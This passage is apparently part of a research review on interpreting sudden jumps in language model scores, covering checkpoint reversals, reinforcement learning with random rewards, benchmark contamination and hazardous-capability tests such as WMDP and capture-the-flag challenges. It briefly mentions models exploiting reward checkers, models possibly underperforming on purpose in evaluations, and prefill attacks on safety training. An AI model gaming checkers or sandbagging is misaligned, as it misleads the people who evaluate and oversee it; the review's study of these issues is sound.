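The model also switched at different times on different sets of questions. Wen and colleagues tested the swapped labels on two collections of film reviews, and the correlation between the scores across checkpoints was 0.43. The correlation between scores on reviews and scores on questions sorted by topic was below 0.1. Scores on reworded versions of the same reviews rose and fell together, and correlations were higher in larger models. Still, a checkpoint that generalises well on one set of questions may follow a shallow pattern on another that seems to require the same skill.

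In an earlier version of the same study, Wen and colleagues compared several measures of complexity with scores on their own tests. Even after they picked the best layer for each measure, the average correlations were only 0.45 to 0.54, and random numbers reached 0.4 when selected in the same way. Checkpoints that generalised well could be simple or complex by these measures. This bears on Li and colleagues' routing measures, which rest on the idea that simpler, more widely shared computation generalises better. Wen and colleagues did not include expert pathways, which might correlate more strongly with the scores, but their results are a reason to test those pathways on scores that fall as well as rise.

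### What a jump means if it can reverse

If scores can reverse like this, a jump doesn't establish that a gain is permanent. Researchers would have to test later checkpoints to see whether the gain lasted, and vary the questions to see how far it extended. Li and colleagues could not have seen most reversals of this kind, because their checkpoints were 25 times as far apart as Wen and colleagues'. They also focused on questions that the model kept getting right once it had started to, which excludes those on which it kept switching between right and wrong answers.

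A low score is just as uncertain. Anyone who tested only the 2.19-trillion-token checkpoint would have concluded that OLMo3 could not ignore the sequence, although it had done so 20 billion tokens earlier. OLMo3 recovered within one interval without returning to earlier data, whereas the small networks that lost their ability to generalise declined late and after heavy repetition.

Smaller fluctuations can mislead researchers too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models that first trained on artificial sequences with models that did not. In one pair, this early training appeared to raise the BLiMP score by 2.93 points after 10,000 updates, but its average effect over six checkpoints was a decrease of 0.28 points. The apparent effect changed direction in half of the 12 comparisons on BLiMP, but in none on a broader set of tasks. *Signal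 and Noise* (2025) found that some benchmarks fluctuate much more than others between checkpoints, so a change of a few points may be meaningful on one benchmark and not on another.

The choice of checkpoint can also affect what a model learns afterwards. Wen and colleagues chose a 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint that did well on their tests and a 4.9-trillion-token one that did badly. After the same training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8%. After general training that included safety examples, they were tested with attacks that start the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of these attacks and the later one 21%. More training had made the model worse in these respects, although it kept improving on material similar to its training data.

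### The order in which skills appear

Individual scores may be unstable, but models seem to acquire simple skills in a fairly regular order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which predicts that skills appear in a similar order in different models, and that a model learns the parts of a combined skill no later than the combination.

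They tested this on ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using around 20 checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of each run. The 53 simple tasks included copying a string, changing "run" to "running" and naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks combined simple ones. For example, changing "run" to "RUNNING" requires both the right verb form and capital letters. They dated each skill to the first checkpoint at which the model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right.

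The models first learned to copy and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in easy sentences. Next they learned to change letters to capitals, then to change word forms, then to translate and do other tasks that require knowledge. They learned multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning late. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the skills averaged 0.81 across all 45 pairs, ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. The order was similar even between models trained on very different mixtures of text and code.

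Combined skills followed the predicted order in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combination appeared before one of its parts, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences, while some combined versions used single words, so the simple version may have been harder.

The regularity depends on how the researchers define when a model has learned a skill. When they used the first checkpoint at which a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair of models it was only 0.08. Liu and colleagues argue that this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach 80% of a very poor best score early in training. That is reasonable, but the fixed threshold is also biased. The researchers put all the skills a model never acquired into one group at the end of its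 order, so models can agree partly because they fail the same hard tasks. The hypothesis has better support as a claim about which tasks are harder than as a claim about when models learn them.

Reversals like OLMo3's could also distort the dates, since a score might pass 80% and then collapse. Liu and colleagues partly guarded against this with a stricter definition that required three consecutive checkpoints above 80%, which gave an average correlation of 0.79. Most of their tasks also lacked the tempting wrong answers that Wen and colleagues built into theirs.

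Liu and colleagues then predicted the learning curve of a combined skill without using any of its scores. For each task, they computed a vector by averaging the model's internal activations over questions it had answered correctly. They predicted the combined skill's curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained 68 to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model, and were typically off by 7 to 20 percentage points. When they used only the simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 points.

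The method can fill in a curve that nobody measured, but it cannot yet forecast future skills. It needs correct answers to construct a task's vector, so the model must already be able to do the task at least some of the time. It also uses the other tasks' scores at a checkpoint to predict the task's score at that same checkpoint.

### What outsiders cannot check

Most of these studies used models with public checkpoints, and several also relied on public training data. *Position* argues that such releases make it possible to study how a model's behaviour develops. These releases also allow experiments such as the one described in Ai2's *studying how models learn*, in which researchers restarted training from public checkpoints, inserted new facts into the data, and watched the model learn and later forget them.

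If a developer releases only the finished model, outsiders can test what it does now but cannot reconstruct its training curve, so they cannot tell whether an ability arrived in a jump, grew slowly or came and went several times. If the developer also releases the checkpoints but not the training data, outsiders can see a jump but cannot search the training text for the test questions, as Dalton did, or separate familiar phrases from new ones.

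They also could not tell whether the jump coincided with a change in the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the contents of a 100-billion-token stage that follows the main training, and one set of artificial mathematics problems makes up 5.6% of it. Those problems would be an obvious possible cause of any rise in mathematics scores during that stage. Wen and colleagues left such stages out of their main analysis for this reason, but they could do so only because the developers had published where each stage began.

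## Jumps during reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training favours the attempts that earn a reward. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores of some of Alibaba's Qwen models even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The same procedure did little to improve Meta's Llama3.1-8B. Random rewards cannot teach a model which answers are correct, so the Qwen models must have improved in some other way.

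### Why the reward curve is hard to read

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it runs the model's code on a set of tests. With GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

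(*r* − *r̄*)/σ

Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *r̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

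This alone can produce a jump. Suppose that each update uses 48 problems, with a group of 16 attempts at each, and that the model succeeds once in 2,000 attempts. Only about one group in every three updates contains a success. At a success rate of 5%, about 27 of the 48 groups in each update do. Each success makes further successes more likely, so the reward can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, even if the model already had the method and only came to use it more often.

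A rise in reward has at least four other possible explanations. The model may have learned a new method. It may have learned to write answers in the format that the checker accepts. Training may have led it to give an answer that it had memorised earlier. It may also be exploiting the checker, as AI agents have sometimes done in evaluations. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), a model earned a reward if a certain film quotation appeared anywhere in its output. The researchers added a length penalty so that the model could not earn the reward by rambling.

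### Test questions that Qwen had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data contained the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether they reproduced the rest exactly. This table shows the percentage of questions completed:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
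| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, the figures were 2% and 1%. Qwen's drop on the newer benchmark is hard to explain unless its training data included many of the older questions.

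Answer format accounted for part of the gain on MATH-500. Qwen models not yet trained to chat did much worse when Wu and colleagues put the questions in the official chat template, the markers that lay out a conversation. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent progress during reinforcement learning only brought it up to the score it could already get without the template.

To test random rewards without contamination, the researchers wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. The problems combine whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in up to 20 steps. Answers often have long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost always be zero. They used a graded reward instead:

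*r* = 1 − 0.5 min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 min(|*a* − *b*|/|*b*|, 1)

where *a* is the model's answer and *b* the correct one. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns 0.799.

The researchers trained models on 700 problems and tested them on 300 others, using five-step and ten-step problems in separate runs. Only correct rewards produced steady gains. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score above what it had achieved before training with the best of 16 attempts, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not improve that much. Random rewards made training unstable and gave Qwen at most small gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined Qwen's performance.

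Wu and colleagues suggest that random rewards reinforce whatever a model is already likely to write. GRPO stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has moved about 20% from its value when the model wrote the answers. A token that starts at 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6, so random rewards have little effect on it. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the limit never stops this token's probability from rising. Memorised answers tend to consist of such high-probability tokens.

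The contrast between MATH-500 and RandomCalculation supports contamination as an explanation, but random rewards might have failed on RandomCalculation simply because long decimal arithmetic is unlike a competition problem. The training problems matter too. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained on 10,000 varied prompts from chatbot users, it barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. OLMo 3's score on a set of word problems fell from 86% to about 32% even when it trained on 100 mathematics problems.

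### Tracing the memorised answers

If Qwen had memorised the answers, it is odd that it did not give them before the extra training. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the reason inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tested checkpoints from a run with incorrect rewards on MATH-500. During the run, the model assigned higher probability to the correct answers but became worse at predicting the questions and answers together. Llama became worse at predicting the answers, both alone and together with the questions.

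The researchers concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to the signal. They tested this on questions whose answers had gone from wrong to right, by restoring parts of the trained model to their earlier weights. Restoring the feed-forward parts of layers 18 to 20, which process each position in the text separately, lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%. Restoring layers 21 and 22 lowered it by 6 points. Neither change had much effect on questions whose results had been stable, or on LiveMathBench.

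The researchers chose these MATH-500 questions because the original model had got them wrong, yet it scored 78% on them in this test. Many of its earlier errors may therefore have come from chance or from the way the questions were presented. Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained, a substantial share of a fairly small effect.

Yan and colleagues also found that weakening ten neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, while strengthening them raised it by 4.4. Some effect of this kind is unsurprising, because their method for choosing the neurons favoured those that promote the correct answer. The changes had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench, which is more informative.

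Their most practical experiment was an audit that suppressed the pathway only when a probe detected signs of memorisation. On 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, the audit intervened on 79 and made the model lose 19 of its correct answers. It never intervened on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the probe raised no false alarms there, but the unchanged scores are not evidence that the intervention is harmless to reasoning.

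These interventions are good evidence that a memorisation pathway produced some of the gains, but not that it produced most of them, since 109 of the 128 answers survived the audit. The evidence is weaker for MinervaMath. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated because scores on it rose sharply, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the benchmark's questions in Wu and colleagues' test. On LiveMathBench, the model improved on the same questions whether rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which Yan and colleagues attribute to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

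### Random rewards on new problems

Memorised answers cannot explain gains on problems that did not exist when the model was trained. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains on newly generated arithmetic word problems. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open seven-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning and compared correct rewards with random ones.

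A checkpoint from early in the main training, at 34 billion tokens, barely improved with either correct or random rewards. At the end of that training, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, but random rewards added only 4.3. Training then switched to a more selective mixture of data. After 5 billion tokens of it, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%, and four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

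Mao and colleagues argue that some models already have skills they don't fully use, and that training can make these skills easier to use even when it gives no information about which answers are right. They tested this by training the last two of these checkpoints on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. With answers from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. The later checkpoint gained more from both sets, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the whole difference. Something about the later checkpoint also made it respond more strongly.

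Another experiment replaced the training questions with meaningless tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer after a marker. Accuracy on real questions started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%.

A model practising on meaningless questions can still learn to follow the instruction, so the gain could come from laying out reasoning and answers properly as well as from better use of arithmetic. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing words. The effect was also erratic. Across 12 checkpoints from the later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

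Checkpoints with the same low score can improve by very different amounts during reinforcement learning. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% beforehand, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. A jump during this stage can therefore depend on much earlier learning that had little effect on the score at the time.

### Learning to solve problems from a standing start

The best evidence that a model has learned a new method comes from problems it almost never solved before reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of programming tasks for studying such cases. One group is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could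 not have been in the training data.

They concentrated on puzzles in which the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.02%.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only perfect programs failed because no attempt received any reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit for each test a program passed. This reward stopped rising after about 100 updates, when almost no programs were perfect. Partial credit can be easy to earn without solving the puzzle, since a factory that accepts every robot passes every test where it should accept. But it brought the model close enough to occasional success for the strict reward to work. After the switch to the strict reward,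 fewer than 1% of programs were perfect for about 450 updates. The rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved every type of test puzzle in this family.

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but unlike the modular addition networks, this model was failing its training problems during the plateau, so the jump did not come from a general method replacing memorised answers. The plateau is closer to the example with one success in 2,000 attempts.

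Even with partial credit, the rate of perfect programs stayed at zero throughout on a harder family of puzzles. Training on pattern-recognition puzzles prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, but training on number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty did not.

The researchers tested transfer on a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. They trained the model for 300 updates on 6,000 basic problems. The share of correct programs jumped at around update 200, to about 70%. The model then attempted several kinds of new problem:

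| Test problems | Share solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic problems like those in training | 70–85% |
| Easy, but harder than in training | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| New combinations of practised features | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively different motion, such as perfectly repeating paths | near zero |

The model had solved almost none of the new combinations before training, so it had done more than memorise programs for particular problems. What it learned extends to related cases, but not to every case governed by the same physics.

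However, the strongest evidence of novelty and the strongest evidence of transfer come from different tasks. The sequence puzzles used an unfamiliar language, but all the test puzzles came from the same family. The ball simulations tested transfer more widely, but the untrained model could already solve some basic ones, and programs of this kind are popular online. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to assemble familiar pieces of code reliably.

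### Counting successes over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes models find solutions they could already produce. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

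1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first on 5% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 80% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.5% | 41.8% | 99.7% |
| After training | 40.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Yue and colleagues found that the trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the original model solves more problems when both are given many attempts. This pattern held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On MinervaMath, for instance, an original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On one competition test, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

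Many attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems it solved from a set of school-level word problems, and to five of six from a harder competition test. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

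By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its score no matter how many attempts it was allowed. Yue and colleagues concluded that such training can introduce new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning is limited to those the original model could already produce.

### Replies from 2026

The overall pass@*k* score can hide new successes among a larger number of losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked 976 held-out problems as Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained. At the start, the model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of them. After 20 epochs, it could solve 38 of those 265, but it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 it had solved before.

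Luck may partly explain the apparent improvement on many of the 38 problems. Going from no successes in 256 attempts to one is only weak evidence of improvement. If the true success rate has not changed, five successes will all fall in the later batch about 3% of the time. Only three of the 38 problems had five or more successes, and with so many problems, a few of these could arise by chance.

Chen and colleagues also updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, using a version of the algorithm that can still learn from such groups. On difficult tests, this raised pass@256 above the original model's score. Because every attempt was wrong, the updates could only make wrong answers less likely. That might uncover a rare correct method, but it gives the model no successful example of a new one.

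The effect of training also varies by task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that pass@1024 usually fell on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, training a Qwen model on mathematics raised its pass@1024 from 34% to 51% and its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a possible explanation. If training reduces success on hard problems that the original model could occasionally solve, the original must overtake the trained model as the number of attempts grows, but otherwise it need not. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when a model's most common answer is right and does harm when the right answer is present but less common.

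Cheng and colleagues classified the methods in the Qwen model's solutions and found that the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Even so, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a method is new, because a method the original model used 5% of the time would be absent from 44% of such sets of attempts.

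Clay and colleagues argue that the apparent limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one competition problem on 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%, while adding credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. However, the model was trained and tested on the same problem, so it could have learned that solution without learning a method for solving others.

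Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks with every step. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model can then solve problems that were practically out of reach, without learning any new kind of step. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also favours existing skills as the explanation, reporting that training changed which answers a model produced but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

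The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a conditional consensus that training sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. That fits most of these results. Sun and colleagues' sequence puzzles are the hardest to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning only selects among existing solutions, although partial credit gave the model information that a right-or-wrong reward would not have.

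### Separating the five explanations

To interpret a jump, researchers would need to run several tests on checkpoints from before and after it. They should check the format first, by trying several prompt layouts and accepting a correct answer wherever it appears. Otherwise, a model that is marked down for presentation will look incapable in every other test. The other tests use new problems, many attempts and a checker that was not used in training.

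| Explanation | Expected results |
|---|---|
| Answer format | The gain mostly disappears when both checkpoints get a suitable prompt and lenient marking |
| Memorised answers | The model can complete old test questions from fragments, and the gain does not extend to new problems of the same kind and difficulty |
| Exploiting the checker | The gain shrinks under hidden tests or when people read the solutions |
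| More frequent use of an existing method | The earlier checkpoint solves new problems in the same way, but rarely |
| A new method | The earlier checkpoint fails over very many attempts, and the later one solves new problems, including harder ones and new combinations |

It also helps to run the same training in parallel with random rewards. If this produces the same gain, the gain did not depend on the information in the correct rewards. That would be evidence against the training having taught a new method, but it would not show whether the gain came from format, memory or easier access to an existing skill.

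The same jump can have several explanations, and both format and contamination seem to apply to Qwen's jump on MATH-500, so researchers should measure how much of the gain remains under each test. Whether a method appears new or just rare also depends on the number of attempts. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and reinforcement learning can turn a rate that low into reliable success.

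## Whether a hazardous-capability score reflects recall or ability

Researchers can disregard a gain in a mathematics score that comes from memorised answers, because anyone can look those answers up. Recall is harder to dismiss in a test of hazardous capability. A person planning harm may lack the facts the model remembers, and those facts are equally useful whether the model memorised them or worked them out.

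How useful recall is outside a test depends on what the model recalls. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common test of hacking skill, a deliberately vulnerable program or system hides a secret string called the flag, and anyone who submits the flag passes. A model gets full marks whether it remembers the flag itself or how to find it. The flag is useless outside the test, but the method may work on real systems with the same weakness.

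How much a recalled fact matters also depends on who is asking. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. AI can supply some missing rungs, such as information, plans and help with failures, but not materials or a laboratory. A recalled fact may therefore matter a great deal to a well-equipped group that lacks it, but very little to a novice with no equipment or an expert who already knows it.

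Trials with human participants suggest that information helps most with tasks done on a computer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review a randomised trial with 153 participants, in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they got slightly further with the intermediate steps. Another study used eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and found that novices with a model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The tasks in the two studies were too different for a direct comparison. Chan and colleagues also cite an argument that such trials understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume.

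Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so evaluators can give a model a complete task and check the result automatically. This makes security challenges the best place to study whether a hazardous-capability score comes from recall or ability.

### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, uses four-option multiple-choice questions to test knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry, and a cybersecurity section. Its developers, from more than 20 academic institutions, consultancies and companies, removed sensitive information before publishing it. They also intended it for testing methods that try to make a trained model forget hazardous knowledge.

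By the lookup-table formula given earlier, a model that scores 84% would know about 79% of the answers and guess the rest. But WMDP is public, so the model may have memorised some of those answers from the test itself. The questions also have the same format as those in MMLU, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice with multiple-choice questions raised scores.

Suppose a developer tests checkpoints during training and sees the WMDP score jump. Rewording the questions and removing the answer options would help rule out memorised answers and practice with the format. If the score stayed higher, the model would probably have learned more about the subject, which could be worrying in itself. But the higher score wouldn't show that the model could carry out an attack, because the test only requires it to pick the correct statement from four in a single step. An attack would also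 require it to decide what to try, notice when it has failed, and change its approach.

### Knowledge without matching results

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared Nova Premier with Amazon's earlier model, Nova Pro. Nova Premier did clearly better on a collection of public cybersecurity questions, but no better on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past professional-level competitions. Krishna and colleagues concluded that greater knowledge had not made the model more capable of real attacks.

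That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because safeguards were active during the test. The researchers describe six attempts in detail. Nova Premier solved one simple challenge. In another, content filters stopped it before it produced the final code. In the other four, it identified a reasonable approach but didn't finish, which the researchers mostly attribute to safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. If they are right, the flat score partly reflects what the model was willing or allowed to do, and its underlying ability may have improved. Otherwise, the model could plan an attack but not complete one. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, or whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

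In biology, by contrast, the WMDP score barely changed while scores on two other tests rose. Nova Premier scored 84% on WMDP's biology questions, 2 points above Nova Pro, and 66% on its chemistry questions, 3 points above. The chemistry gain is only about 12 questions, so it could be due to chance. But on a test of finding the right correction for a faulty laboratory procedure, the score rose from 34% to 48%, and on a harder test with open-ended answers it rose from 10% to 23%. These were still written tests, so they don't show that the model could help someone complete the work in a laboratory.

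Outside experts also graded Nova Premier's answers to 120 biology prompts, none of which appeared word for word in WMDP. The model answered 78 directly, and the experts gave those answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. They judged that the model had a capability necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's danger threshold.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes the distinction part of its design. It divides its biological and chemical tests into those of knowledge and those of experimental design, which covers planning experiments and fixing faulty procedures. Its cybersecurity tests include WMDP, Cybench and ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. This table compares Meta's Code World Model with three other open models:

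| Model | WMDP cybersecurity score | Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 | Average share of steps completed on practice machines | Practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% | 0 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% | 0 |

Ranking the four models by WMDP knowledge score puts the one that solved the fewest Cybench challenges first and the one that solved the most last. Those two models differ by four challenges, which could easily be chance, and four models are too few to establish that knowledge and practical results are unrelated.

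On the practice machines, the two models with the most knowledge did complete more steps. Whenever a model failed a step, the testers gave it the result and let it try the next step. Knowledge may help more in a test like this than in one where the model has to connect the steps itself. An attacker with some expertise could supply the missing results in the same way, so partial success isn't necessarily harmless.

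General knowledge is an even poorer guide. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared seven models that all scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their Cybench scores ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%.

Low practical scores also go out of date quickly. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one set of long hacking tasks at the end of 2025. The strongest closed models began solving some of them within months, and Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, later solved some as well.

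### Rewriting challenges that models can already solve

Cybench and similar collections draw on past competitions, and many of the solutions are online. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested whether models depend on familiar details by rewriting known challenges without changing how to solve them. They call the versions of one challenge a challenge family.

They chose 16 challenges written in the programming language Python, all of which leading models could already solve. Their software produced 23 new versions of each and used the known solution to confirm that every version still worked. They then tested 13 configurations of nine models, five times on each version, which gives 1,040 attempts for every type of change:

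| Change to the program | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions | 95.1% |
| Redundant functions | 94.3% |
| Redundant loops | 88.5% |
| Comments, conditions, functions and loops together | 64.0% |
| The same combination, with new names | 55.7% |
| Processing by a tool that disguises and compresses code | 28.4% |

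The models evidently weren't relying on recognisable names. They also did well with any one kind of clutter, but much worse when the researchers combined all four. The combined version was about as long as the others, so length alone can't explain the drop. Success fell as low as 22.9% in the hardest versions, which used the disguising tool along with other changes.

Even that figure overstates the models' ability, because three of the 16 challenges require little more than running the supplied program. The models solved those three almost regardless of how the researchers changed the code. If they always solved them, they succeeded on only about 5 to 12% of attempts at the other 13 after the disguising tool had processed the code.

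The failures don't fit well with the idea that the models had memorised the original challenges. In 97.9% of them, the model ran out of its 200,000-token allowance, and only 1.1% ended with repeated wrong answers. Models nearly doubled their use of software tools on the combined versions, searching for relevant passages and inspecting the code around them. In one failed attempt that Honarvar and colleagues examined, the model recognised that the code was compressed but made an error in its program for unpacking it, and had used most of its allowance by the time it fixed the program. A larger allowance might have raised the scores.

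Memorised flags are an especially poor explanation, because rewriting the program doesn't change the flag, and a model that remembered it could have submitted it without reading the code. The steep drop suggests that, on most challenges, the models needed to understand the program they were given.

The models could still have been recalling the method. Every version of a challenge has the same weakness and solution, so a model that had read a walkthrough could apply it to unfamiliar code. In the programming-contest experiment described earlier, a model trained to imitate solutions lost all its improvement when the problems' stories were changed. The hacking results are better evidence of ability, because changing names had almost no effect, but Honarvar and colleagues changed only the appearance of each challenge. Testing whether a model can find a method for itself requires new challenges.

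### Live competitions

Organisers hold hundreds of capture-the-flag competitions a year, so new challenges appear constantly. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) introduces a system that enters AI agents in live competitions, before solutions have been published. All the agents share one team account, but each sees only its own progress. The system forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so several agents can solve the same challenge without distorting the competition.

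Lee and colleagues tested three models, each with two sets of agent software, in five competitions in 2025. They allowed three attempts per challenge, with a budget of about $3 per attempt. The average success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of competition problems from 2017 to 2023. All six combinations of model and software did better on the older set.

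Memorised solutions could explain the gap, since the models' training data ran to 2024 or later and many of the old solutions were online. The live challenges could also have been harder. Ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, suggest the difficulty was broadly similar, but they apply to whole competitions rather than individual challenges. Lee and colleagues accept they can't separate the two explanations. The gap was about the same for every model, between 2.2 and 2.4 times, as one would expect if the live challenges were simply harder.

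The numbers are also small. Judging by the percentages, there were 176 live challenges, and each combination solved between 9 and 17 of them. The competitions ended before the researchers could repeat the tests enough times to estimate the uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of memory by telling two of the models to rely on their own reasoning and not use any knowledge of the particular challenge. Successes on the older set fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 attempts, each of which allowed three tries. The researchers take this as a sign of contamination. The evidence is weak, because the difference could be chance and nobody knows whether a model can follow such an instruction. The instruction might also have discouraged the models from using legitimate security knowledge.

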